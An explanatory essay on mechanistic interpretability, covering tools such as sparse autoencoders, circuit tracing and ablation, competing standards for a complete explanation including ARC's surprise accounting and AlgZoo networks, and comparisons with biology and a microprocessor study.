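# Whether interpretability research can be completed, and what partial understanding of a model is useful

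## What interpretability research studies

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained artificial intelligence model behaves as it does, especially by studying what happens inside it. Most of the work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of stored numbers called parameters. It takes in a text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a longer answer, a program repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

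A language model's parameters are set by training, not written by a programmer. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to make the model's predictions about a huge body of text slightly better. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only this process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Someone who writes an ordinary program to look up capital cities can explain the table it stores and the code that reads it. A language model can also name capitals, but no one wrote the mechanism it uses, and no one knows in advance where in the model to find it.

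Anyone who has a network's parameters can read all of them, and can also record every activation, meaning every number the network computes while processing an input. They can also overwrite an activation partway through and see what changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts this with the brain, whose internal states are far harder to observe or alter. But this access does not by itself explain what the numbers mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to explain them by identifying the internal computations that produce a behaviour.

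### The tools, tried on one sentence

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The model continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised an ending for sentences like this one during training. Both would produce the same output, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

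Haiku, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It keeps a long list of numbers at each token's position in the text, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Attention layers move information from one position to another. The layers between them process each position separately, using units called neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list and applies a simple function to it to produce the neuron's activation.

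Searching for a single neuron that represents Texas mostly fails, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input or the task) than it has neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. A feature is then a direction in the space of activations, and a space with a few thousand dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. Neurons can also respond to several unrelated things when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

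If features are directions, a second network can learn to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations *h* at one place in the model, turns them into a much longer list *z* that is mostly zeros, and rebuilds *h* from it. Training minimises

‖*h* − D(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where D is the rebuilding step. The squared term penalises a poor copy, and the term with λ penalises using many entries of *z* at once. Each entry stands for one candidate feature, which researchers label by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The label is an interpretation, and the rebuilt activations never match the originals exactly. Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of this method with 30 million features. On the Dallas prompt they found active features for Texas, for capitals, and for being about to output "Austin".

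To explain how one active feature leads to another, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected internal parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Lindsey's team calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later ones, dropped the weak links and manually grouped features with similar meanings. In the resulting diagram, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with the capital features to promote "Austin". The diagram also shows a shortcut that skips the state, so the answer to the original question is that the model uses both routes.

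Diagrams of this kind are greatly simplified. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) studied the same sentence in one of Google's Gemma models. Their graph has 1,182 features even after they removed the less influential parts, while the public hand-made summary uses 22.

The diagram also describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Researchers test it by ablation, which means removing or overwriting an internal part of the model and seeing what changes. When Lindsey's team suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced words that were not capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This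 swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, because if Haiku had purely memorised the sentence, there would be no representation of the state to replace.

A result from one sentence is weak evidence. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 100 questions of the same form. The middle step was a US state in half of the questions and a country in the other half. An automated method found the middle step in 97 of them. Suppressing that step lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised that probability. This is good evidence that the step is common and that it matters. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that an intervention shows only that changing this part changes the output under the conditions tested. It does not show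 that the part is *the* mechanism, or that it would matter on other kinds of prompts.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations. For the Dallas case, they would record activations at one layer on many prompts that mention cities, label each with the city's state, and test whether the classifier can predict the state on new prompts. Success would show that the state can be decoded at that layer, but not that the model uses it. The probe might even have computed the state itself. *Excess Separability* (2026) recounts that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input, and "Texas" is computable from "Dallas". The standard precaution is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those equally well, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Failure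 is also hard to interpret, because the property may be present in a form that a simple probe misses.

Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's behavior, whereas probes only measure what is in its activations. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, the researcher Atticus Geiger describes the basic method, which is to average the model's activations on angry texts and on calm texts, then subtract the calm average from the angry one. Adding the difference to later activations should make the model's output angrier, and subtracting it should make the output calmer. One could build a Texas-minus-California vector the same way and subtract it while the model processes the Dallas prompt. If the model then answered "Sacramento", the direction would clearly influence the answer, but the experiment would not show how the model reaches it.

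The easiest evidence to collect is what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Haiku wrote none in the Dallas example. If it had first written that Dallas is in Texas, that would have matched the two-step route but left out the shortcut. Written accounts can also be wrong. When Lindsey's team asked Haiku for 36 + 59, it used two parallel paths, one estimating that the sum was near 92 and one establishing that it ended in 5. When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Models learn to explain addition from human explanations, separately from how they learn to do it.

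### Predicting, changing and understanding

Researchers may want to predict what a model will do, change what it does, or understand it, in the sense of knowing which internal steps produce its behaviour. (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes this sense of "prediction" from the machine learning term for a model's own output.) Geiger sorts the field's methods along these lines. Sharkey and colleagues instead connect the three aims, defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. Their definition has the advantage of making understanding testable, but it obscures how often researchers can achieve one of these aims without the others.

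Anyone who has run the Dallas prompt a hundred times can predict the answer without knowing how the model produces it. Even predictions that draw on the model's internals can be of little help in changing the model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B with questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. The paper then tried to make the model admit ignorance by pushing its activations along a chosen direction. With a direction computed from average activations, the model declined to answer less often and made up more answers. A direction built from the model's output vocabulary did better, but only cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%.

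The same experimenters also found a direction that worked for both detection and control. Gemma habitually wraps a certain data format in formatting marks, and this direction detected the habit and, when added, removed it on every test question. So the gap between detection and control depends on the behaviour, and the angle between the detecting and controlling directions did not predict which behaviours could be steered. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, suggests part of the reason. Two sets of directions that differed markedly from each other classified the model's errors about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, where chance is about a third), so good classification does not identify what to change.

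People often change how a model behaves without understanding the model, either by rewriting the prompt or by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. Geiger considers both strong baselines, thinks researchers too seldom compare steering with them, and knows of no setting yet where steering is clearly better.

An instructive dispute concerns edits to single facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the older model GPT-2 XL completes with "Seattle". They ran the model normally, then with the building's name obscured by random noise, and then with the noise still present but selected activations restored to their normal values. If restoring these activations brought "Seattle" back, they mattered to the answer. The strongest effects before the final layers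 came from the middle of the network, at the last token of the name. The team then changed the parameters of one middle layer so that the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. Understanding how the model recalled a fact seemed to have led directly to a way of changing it.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether knowing where a fact is located helps to edit it, using 652 facts in the model GPT-J. The edits worked very well, even for facts that the tracing method had located in layers quite different from the one edited. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and knowing where a fact was located explained a further 0.1%. The reason that had motivated the edits therefore did not explain their success, and knowing more about a fact's location did not provide a better way to change it.

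Understanding a model can still help control it. The tracing method finds parts that affect the output, which is a limited kind of understanding. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) instead sought the layers that perform a particular stage of the computation, retrieving a fact. For example, they looked for the layers where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the activations at the athlete's name. In three models of seven to nine billion parameters, edits confined to those layers held up better when the question was asked in another format, and the models relearned the old fact less readily. Edits to parts chosen for their effect on the output often did no better than changing the whole model.

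We can also understand how a model works without being able to predict its output. Patel and colleagues found the middle step both in questions that Gemma got wrong and in those it got right. Knowing that the model reaches the correct state is therefore not enough to predict whether it will name the correct capital. We would also need to know what else competes for the output, which a diagram of 22 features leaves out.

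Researchers disagree about how much of this remainder they should try to explain. Barez and colleagues describe one camp that works on immediate safety uses without waiting for full understanding, and another that wants a complete causal account of a model's computation even at great expense. The choice between them depends on whether the work can be finished, so that nothing relevant about a model remains unexplained, and on what is worth knowing about a model before then.

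## What would count as a complete explanation of a model

Judging whether interpretability research can be completed requires a test that a complete explanation would pass. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, before its priorities moved towards nearer-term safety work, Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. The team planned to decompose the networks into interpretable components and describe how the components interact. This plan doesn't include a way to tell when the work is complete. Researchers have proposed several tests, but they disagree even on whether a human has to understand the explanation.

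### Answers, features and circuits

The most intuitive standard is that an explanation is complete if a person who has it can answer any question about the model without simply handing the question to another system. The first reader to reply to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, sets out this standard and argues that nobody can meet it, because models take in more of the world's detail during training than a human mind can hold.

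A defender might relax the standard by giving the person plenty of time and letting them look up only the details that bear on each question. The reply is that nobody can be sure which details those are without examining the rest. To be certain that Claude 3.5 Haiku will output "Austin" however someone words the Dallas question, one must rule out every other mechanism in the model that could override the route through Texas.

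A still weaker standard is to accept strong arguments that fall short of proof. The same reader is less hopeful about this than before, and cites two obstacles that researchers have met in practice. One is self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when an experimenter disables an earlier part. The other is negative heads, which are attention components that work against the output promoted by the rest of the network. In both cases, a part's effect depends on other parts that the explanation may have left out. Someone who settles for good but inconclusive answers has also given up on completeness, and is doing much the same work as researchers who never aimed for it.

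Gao concedes that "full understanding" has no precise definition, but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it, and proposes two kinds of measurement. In the first, researchers write an explanation of when a feature is active, such as "mentions of Texas". Someone who sees only this explanation and a text then predicts the feature's activation at every token. The experimenters replace the real activations with the predicted ones and run the rest of the network. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation contains everything about the feature that the model's performance depends on. Passing this test is much harder than labelling a feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, because the predictions must also be right where the feature is weakly active.

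Gao's second measurement is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Circuit researchers often divide this into three criteria. Let *M* be the whole model, *C* the proposed circuit, and F(*X*) the model's score on some task when researchers ablate every part not in *X*.

- Faithfulness: F(*C*) is close to F(*M*), so the circuit alone does the task about as well as the model.
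- Completeness: for every subset *K* of the circuit, F(*C* without *K*) is close to F(*M* without *K*), so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
- Minimality: for every part *v* of the circuit, there is some subset *K* such that removing *v* as well as *K* clearly changes the circuit's score.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect backup routes that a circuit leaves out. A circuit with only Haiku's two-step route might still produce "Austin", which would make it faithful. But it is incomplete if removing the Texas step breaks the circuit while the full model can still use its shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Researchers test only a selection of a large circuit's subsets because there are too many to test them all; a circuit with 20 parts already has about a million. Completeness also applies to a single task, so a model could have a complete circuit for naming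 capitals and be otherwise unexplained.

These criteria test which parts matter but not what the parts do. Causal scrubbing, the method Gao names for testing circuits, tests both. It starts from a hypothesis about what each part computes, which implies that some differences between inputs don't affect that part. The experimenters then replace the part's activations with activations from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, if one part represents only which state a city is in, replacing its activations for Dallas with its activations for Houston should still produce the answer "Austin". The experimenters also replace the activations of parts outside the circuit with activations from arbitrary other texts. If performance drops, the hypothesis has left out something that matters.

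Gao's own team uses a test that Gao says falls short of full causal scrubbing. The team sets everything outside the circuit to its average activation over general training text. This is stricter than the test in earlier work, which averaged over examples of the task alone. Those averages can preserve information about the task, such as the fact that the answer to a question about capitals is a city.

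Gao writes that the strongest metrics researchers can devise "give a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", but does not name them. This is a reason to continue, since it means the field has not run out of ways to measure improvement. But a metric on which every method scores zero cannot show which method is better, so researchers have to use weaker metrics and tighten them gradually. Gao also sees an incentive problem, because a circuit that passes a stricter test looks no more impressive in a paper than an earlier circuit that passed a looser one.

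### Explanations that leave no surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, defines an explanation without reference to a human reader. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) defines an explanation of a model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For simple tasks, ARC estimates the model's accuracy instead, since the two are closely related.

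The usual way to estimate accuracy is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting the correct answers. A mechanistic estimate is instead deduced from the model's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs, while the only structural argument available suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator may adjust its estimate only for those hundred of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, because it has no structural argument that the others are similar. To return 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

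Mechanistic estimates can be very poor. If a model picks one of ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, even before anyone has studied the model. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways. The practical method compares an estimate's squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation. The other method is surprise accounting, which ARC uses to define full understanding.

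Surprise accounting measures surprise in bits. Learning the answer to a yes-or-no question that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit, and an event with a probability of one in 2ᵏ costs *k* bits. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts every check in the explanation whose result was not certain in advance. The second measures how surprising the model's accuracy still is to someone who has the explanation. With no explanation, the first part is zero and the second is large. An explanation that lists many facts without explaining why they are true lowers the second part only by raising the first.

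ARC says that a model is fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. If training in effect picked out a one-in-a-million setting of the parameters, it applied about 20 bits of optimisation, so the total surprise under a full explanation should be no more than about 20 bits. The reasoning is that training made the model unusual, so an explanation should need no more coincidences than training introduced.

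### Finding the second-largest number

AlgZoo is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. ARC has spent the most time on those that receive a list of numbers and must report the position of the second-largest. They take in the numbers one at a time and keep a short list of internal values, *h*, which they update at each step:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*W*ʰʰ*h*ₜ + *W*ʰⁱ*x*ₜ)

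Here *x*ₜ is the next number, the *W*s are tables of parameters, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third table, *W*ᵒʰ, turns *h* into a score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. The inputs are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has ten parameters and handles lists of two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, so the second-largest is the smaller. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. To explain why it is so accurate, ARC looks at Δ, the score for the second position minus the score for the first. Δ should be negative when *x*₁ is larger and positive when *x*₀ is larger.

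If we plot the two inputs on a plane, ReLU divides the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge the network's behaviour is linear:

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

with both coefficients positive. In four of the wedges the same input is always the larger one, and knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that the answer is right. The other two wedges contain the line where *x*₀ equals *x*₁. There the network can be right on both sides of the line only if its two coefficients are equal. They are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048. The network's dividing line therefore deviates from the true one by a tiny angle in each of these wedges, and the two angles add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the share of inputs that fall in the gap is about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. That is very close to the error rate that ARC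 measured.

The surprise of this explanation is the sum of its checks:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 entries of *W*ʰʰ is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of 4 wedges | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in each of 2 wedges | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Almost no surprise remains after that, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the last two wedges almost equal. This judgement is the weakest step in the case for calling the network fully understood. The estimate also does well on ARC's practical test, since it took a handful of operations where sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. ARC could also use what it had learned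 to construct by hand a network of the same size that never makes a mistake.

ARC used a method close to brute force, going through the wedges one by one. In a deeper network the number of such regions grows exponentially, and checking them all would soon take more bits than storing the parameters. ARC would not call that understanding, even if every check were correct.

The next network has 32 parameters, handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC shortened the checking by using approximate symmetries. Parts of the network behave almost like mirror images of one another, so one check can cover several regions. The resulting estimates are about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than it was for the smaller one. It again built a better version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

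The third network has 432 parameters. It keeps 16 internal values, which ARC calls neurons, handles lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Brute force is out of the question at this size, so ARC looked for interpretable features and found several. Numbering the neurons from 0, their approximate values are:

- Neuron 2 holds the largest number so far, leaving out the latest one (or zero, if every number has been negative).
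- Neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raises that maximum.
- Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number.
- Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same difference as neuron 7, except that the maximum leaves out one earlier number. For neuron 6 this is the second-latest number and for neuron 1 the third-latest.

Taking the maximum of all the numbers except one is useful for this task, because when the number left out is the largest, the result is the second-largest. ARC took the idea further and designed a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time.

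ARC has a good account of how a network could do this task, and of what five of this network's neurons do. By the standards of much interpretability research, that would be a success. But most of the other 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, and ARC has no description of them. The hand-built network has 22 neurons, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it. Every formula in the list above is also approximate, and the errors, which ARC has not tracked, grow as the neurons get more complicated. As a result, nobody can deduce from the five descriptions that the accuracy is 95.3% rather than, say, 85%. By ARC's definition, the explanation is incomplete because it does not yield an adequate estimate.

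### Whether anyone has met the challenge

ARC published the 432-parameter network with a challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the network's accuracy at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the parameters and averaging the method's error over many altered copies of the network. Meeting this challenge would be easier than fully understanding the network, but ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough.

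Two readers worked on the problem in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that four neurons follow a simple formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fit very well overall (R² = 0.992, where 1 is perfect), but less well on some subsets of inputs. This reader only partly understood how the parameters produce the pattern and had not examined most of the other neurons.

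The other reader, Keane, went further and set every input except the two largest to zero. This raised the network's accuracy to 100%, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that the internal values follow a spiral as the list goes on, with the angle encoding a position. A smaller correction distinguishes lists in which the largest number comes first from lists in which the second-largest does. Someone then asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, deducing such correlations from the parameters instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each moment, which made the rest of the calculation linear. But this produced a different set of equations for every pair of positions and did not yield an accuracy estimate, and Keane was unsure whether it met the brief.

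No person or AI system appears to have found a solution since then. In his August 31 talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Jacob Hilton (2026) still described models of this size as "remarkably challenging to fully interpret", and the easier target of matching sampling as surprisingly difficult. Hilton leads research at ARC and would probably know of a success.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling on wide, untrained networks of a simple layered type with random parameters. It calculates averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations layer by layer. The advantage is greatest for rare outputs. With the computation needed to draw *N* samples, the method sometimes came within 30% of the true probability of events a hundred times rarer than 1 in *N*, which sampling would almost always miss.

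ARC has since started a public contest to improve on this, with at least $100,000 in prizes. According to its co-organiser AIcrowd, the existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and methods for trained networks are the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard". A random network, unlike a trained one, has no learned mechanism to explain, so a method that beats sampling on one is evidence that the mathematics works, but not that anyone can explain what training produces.

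### The matching sampling principle

Behind the challenge is a general conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle. Take any network design *M*, with parameters θ. Its input has two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and the aim is to estimate the average output over all *x* for a given *c*. The conjecture is that for every design there is an estimator *G*, and for every setting of θ an explanation π not much longer than θ itself, such that for any error tolerance ε:

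- *G* takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² samples;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most what those samples would give, E꜀[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − Eₓ[*M*θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E꜀[Varₓ(*M*θ(*c*, *x*))];
- *G* is mechanistic.

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The right-hand side is the usual error of an average of 1/ε² samples. The statement is not fully formal, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

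The context closes a loophole in ARC's first version, which had no *c*. There, the explanation could consist of the network's average output, and the estimator could copy it. With contexts, the estimator has to answer a question chosen at random from a huge number of possibilities, and a short explanation cannot contain all the answers.

ARC expects that a method that never does worse than sampling will do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a system fails only if three conditions hold at once, each has a probability of one in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of failure is then one in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities takes about three million samples, while observing the failure directly would take around 10¹⁸.

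The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists, so ARC has a second version in which a procedure builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training itself. As a standard, the principle defines precisely what it means to explain all of a network's structure. If the estimator still does worse than sampling, the explanation has missed some structure.

### A perfect lookup table and a readable story

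In extreme cases, an explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a table listing a language model's exact output for every possible input would be too large to fit in any computer, but its predictions would be perfect.

A person with this table could look up what the model will output for a given text, but not which internal steps lead to that output or what would happen if someone changed a parameter. So the table fails the first standard if "any question" includes questions about the inside of the model. If it covers only questions about outputs, the table passes, but so would a copy of the model.

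An explanation can pass the substitution test for features without showing what a feature represents. For example, a table of a feature's exact activation on every input would pass, because substituting those numbers would not reduce performance. Gao also requires that people can understand the explanation, and that requirement has to exclude the table because the performance score does not.

Proposing the whole network as its own circuit is the equivalent of the table, since that circuit is faithful and complete by definition. Minimality normally excludes it because large networks have many parts that do nothing for a given task. But Keane found that disabling almost any neuron in the 432-parameter network badly hurts its accuracy, so a "circuit" of all 16 neurons might pass all three criteria and explain nothing. Causal scrubbing has a similar gap. If a hypothesis treats every difference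 between inputs as important, the test can't replace any activations, so performance cannot fall. Researchers have to add a preference for simpler hypotheses to deal with this.

Surprise accounting already includes that preference. A table with a million yes-or-no entries, none of which follows from anything else, can take a million bits to specify. The 432-parameter network takes fewer than 14,000 bits at the common precision of 32 bits per parameter. The matching sampling principle also excludes the table, because it limits the length of π.

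An explanation can be readable and still give bad predictions. One example is that the 432-parameter network computes ten leave-one-out maxima and compares them. This is true of the network that ARC built by hand, but someone who applied it to the trained network would expect about one mistake in 100, and that network actually makes about one in 21.

Someone who had this story could answer many questions about the network, but would get some of them wrong without noticing. The first standard therefore needs a separate way to check the answers. The three circuit criteria would not expose the story either, since they test which neurons matter, not whether descriptions of those neurons are correct. Causal scrubbing would expose it if the story implied that two inputs were equivalent for some neuron when they were not. Substitution would catch most bad stories but could miss this one, because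 Gao's test measures lost performance, and replacing the neurons' real values with idealised ones might make the network more accurate. The story fails ARC's standard immediately, because the measured accuracy is still surprising given the story.

ARC's standard thus handles both cases better than its rivals do, but it doesn't require that humans be able to understand the explanation, which most people want. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, so that only an algorithm could use it. ARC describes the approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

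The standard also counts some facts as explained even though there is no reason for them. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits, where only the first ten affect the output. Purely by chance, it outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible combinations of those ten bits. A complete explanation would include the fact that only ten bits matter. The estimator would then have to check all 1,024 cases, because there is no further reason why the figure is 49% and not 50%.

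*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes a contest in which the researcher Stephen Casper published trained networks and asked others to find both the rule that had produced the training labels and how each network worked. The solvers of the second puzzle, a small transformer, worked out how it assigned labels but did not find the rule. They argued that looking for the rule in the network was hopeless because the network had never learned it.

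## Closed questions, open-ended fields and the comparison with biology

A question is closed if people can specify in advance what would count as an answer, and the inquiry ends once someone finds one. Closed questions can still be extremely hard. Mathematicians knew what a proof of Fermat's last theorem would have to establish, but it took more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994.

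Number theory, the field that includes the theorem, is open-ended. Its answers keep raising new questions, and number theorists wouldn't conclude from any single result that they had finished. But much of their progress comes from answering closed questions, so an open-ended field can contain any number of them.

Questions about AI models often become closed only when someone states them more exactly. "How does Claude 3.5 Haiku know state capitals?" has no answer that everyone would accept as final, but the experiment in the first section settled the more exact question "If we replace the Texas features with California features on this prompt, will Haiku answer 'Sacramento'?" ARC's surprise accounting and the other tests of a complete explanation are attempts to state the much larger question of whether anyone fully understands a given model exactly enough to close it.

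### Finished maps in biology

Interpretability researchers often compare their field with biology, which is open-ended. Biologists have still finished some very large projects, and afterwards they could explain some things but not others.

The human genome is a string of about three billion letters, each standing for one of four chemical bases, so biologists knew what a complete sequence would look like before they had one. In 2003 the Human Genome Project announced that it had met its own standard for accuracy and coverage, but about 8% of the genome was still missing because the methods of the time could not handle its most repetitive stretches. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled almost all of these gaps in 2022 and finished the last chromosome, the Y, in 2023. Researchers still sequence new genomes because people's genomes differ slightly, but that does not reopen the question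 of what the first one contained.

Once they had the sequence, biologists still had to work out what the genes do. Roughly 20,000 human genes code for proteins, and the role of many remains unclear. One gene can also have several unrelated effects, which may vary between tissues and stages of life, so it is not obvious what a complete list of functions would contain.

The worm *C. elegans* usually has 302 neurons. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of them, traced from thousands of electron microscope images. The diagram helped answer narrow questions, such as which neurons make the worm back away when something touches its head. But nobody can derive the worm's full behaviour from it. The diagram leaves out how each neuron responds to its inputs, as well as chemical signals that pass between neurons with no direct connection.

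Similar gaps remain for the bacterium JCVI-syn3.0, where they are harder to attribute to a large genome or missing data. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by removing genes from a species of *Mycoplasma* until nearly all the remaining ones were necessary, and they assembled the reduced genome from synthetic pieces of DNA. Anyone can read all 473 of its genes, and biologists can delete or alter any of them. Yet in 2016 they could not fully say what 149 of these genes do. For 84 they knew only something general, such as the type of chemical reaction involved, and for about 65 they knew nothing.

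That number has fallen. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, started from 56 proteins whose function was still unknown. They predicted each protein's properties, compared its sequence and likely shape with those of known proteins, and proposed a function for about a quarter, leaving a little over 40 without one. The fair comparison is with the 65, because the 56 exclude genes that biologists understand only in general terms. The proposals are computer predictions and still need laboratory tests.

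Some of the new answers are also puzzling. Several of the proteins the cell needs look like enzymes whose working parts have mutated. One closely resembles a family of bacterial toxins, except that a key amino acid is different, and Mushegian and colleagues cannot say what it does for the cell. The list of necessary genes also depends on what the cell is growing in, so "Which genes does this bacterium need?" is a closed question only for a specified growth medium.

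### A chip with nothing hidden

Biologists still cannot watch everything that happens inside even a minimal cell. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) investigated how much that matters by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed its wiring and all 3,510 transistors, accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor and wire at every moment. Engineers also understand this chip at every level, so the two could check whether the methods gave the right answer.

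One experiment disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and disabling any one of the rest stopped some games but not others. The transistors perform small steps in simple functions such as addition. If disabling a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, it would be naive to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the experiment shows only that this game relied on a particular step.

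Another analysis sorted transistors by their connections and found several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. Some of the apparent types matched real roles, such as storing a value. The methods therefore found structure, but they did not produce the account that computer science students learn, in which the processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the parts that carry it out, stores the result and moves on to the next instruction.

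The transistor experiment closely resembles ablation in a language model, and it is a good reason not to name part of a model after the one behaviour that stops without it. It is weaker evidence that such experiments cannot lead to understanding. Jonas and Kording think the results would have meant more if they had made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. They left such custom programs for future work, since neuroscientists have no equivalent for a brain. Interpretability researchers can at least write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as one that mentions Dallas and one that mentions Oakland.

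In another way, the chip was the easier case. People designed it out of adders, registers and other modules, so a short and accurate description of it certainly existed, whereas training does not guarantee that a model has one.

### What researchers infer from biology

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on circuits, lists many parallels between the two fields in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). Olah compares interpretability researchers to early anatomists, who described what they found before they had any organising principles. Olah also likens the way separately trained models often form the same features and circuits to convergent evolution, as when bats and dolphins independently evolved echolocation. If that is right, studying one model teaches us about others. Olah calls the note speculative and advises readers to take the weaker analogies "with a big grain of salt".

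The microscope let biologists see cells, and Lindsey and colleagues hope that methods for finding features will do the same for language models. They add that the parallel is loose because features, unlike cells, have no clear definition.

In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that the field is trying to be "the biology of AI", and that models may be too complex to ever understand fully. He had earlier thought it plausible that researchers could work out what every neuron does and how they all fit together, but he changed his mind because models turned out to be so messy. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, a model looks up the fact, but it probably also reacts to the word "Jordan" alone, to how common basketball is as an answer, and to the language of the question. A full explanation would have to include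 every such influence. He concluded that interpretability, like biology, can be very useful without being complete.

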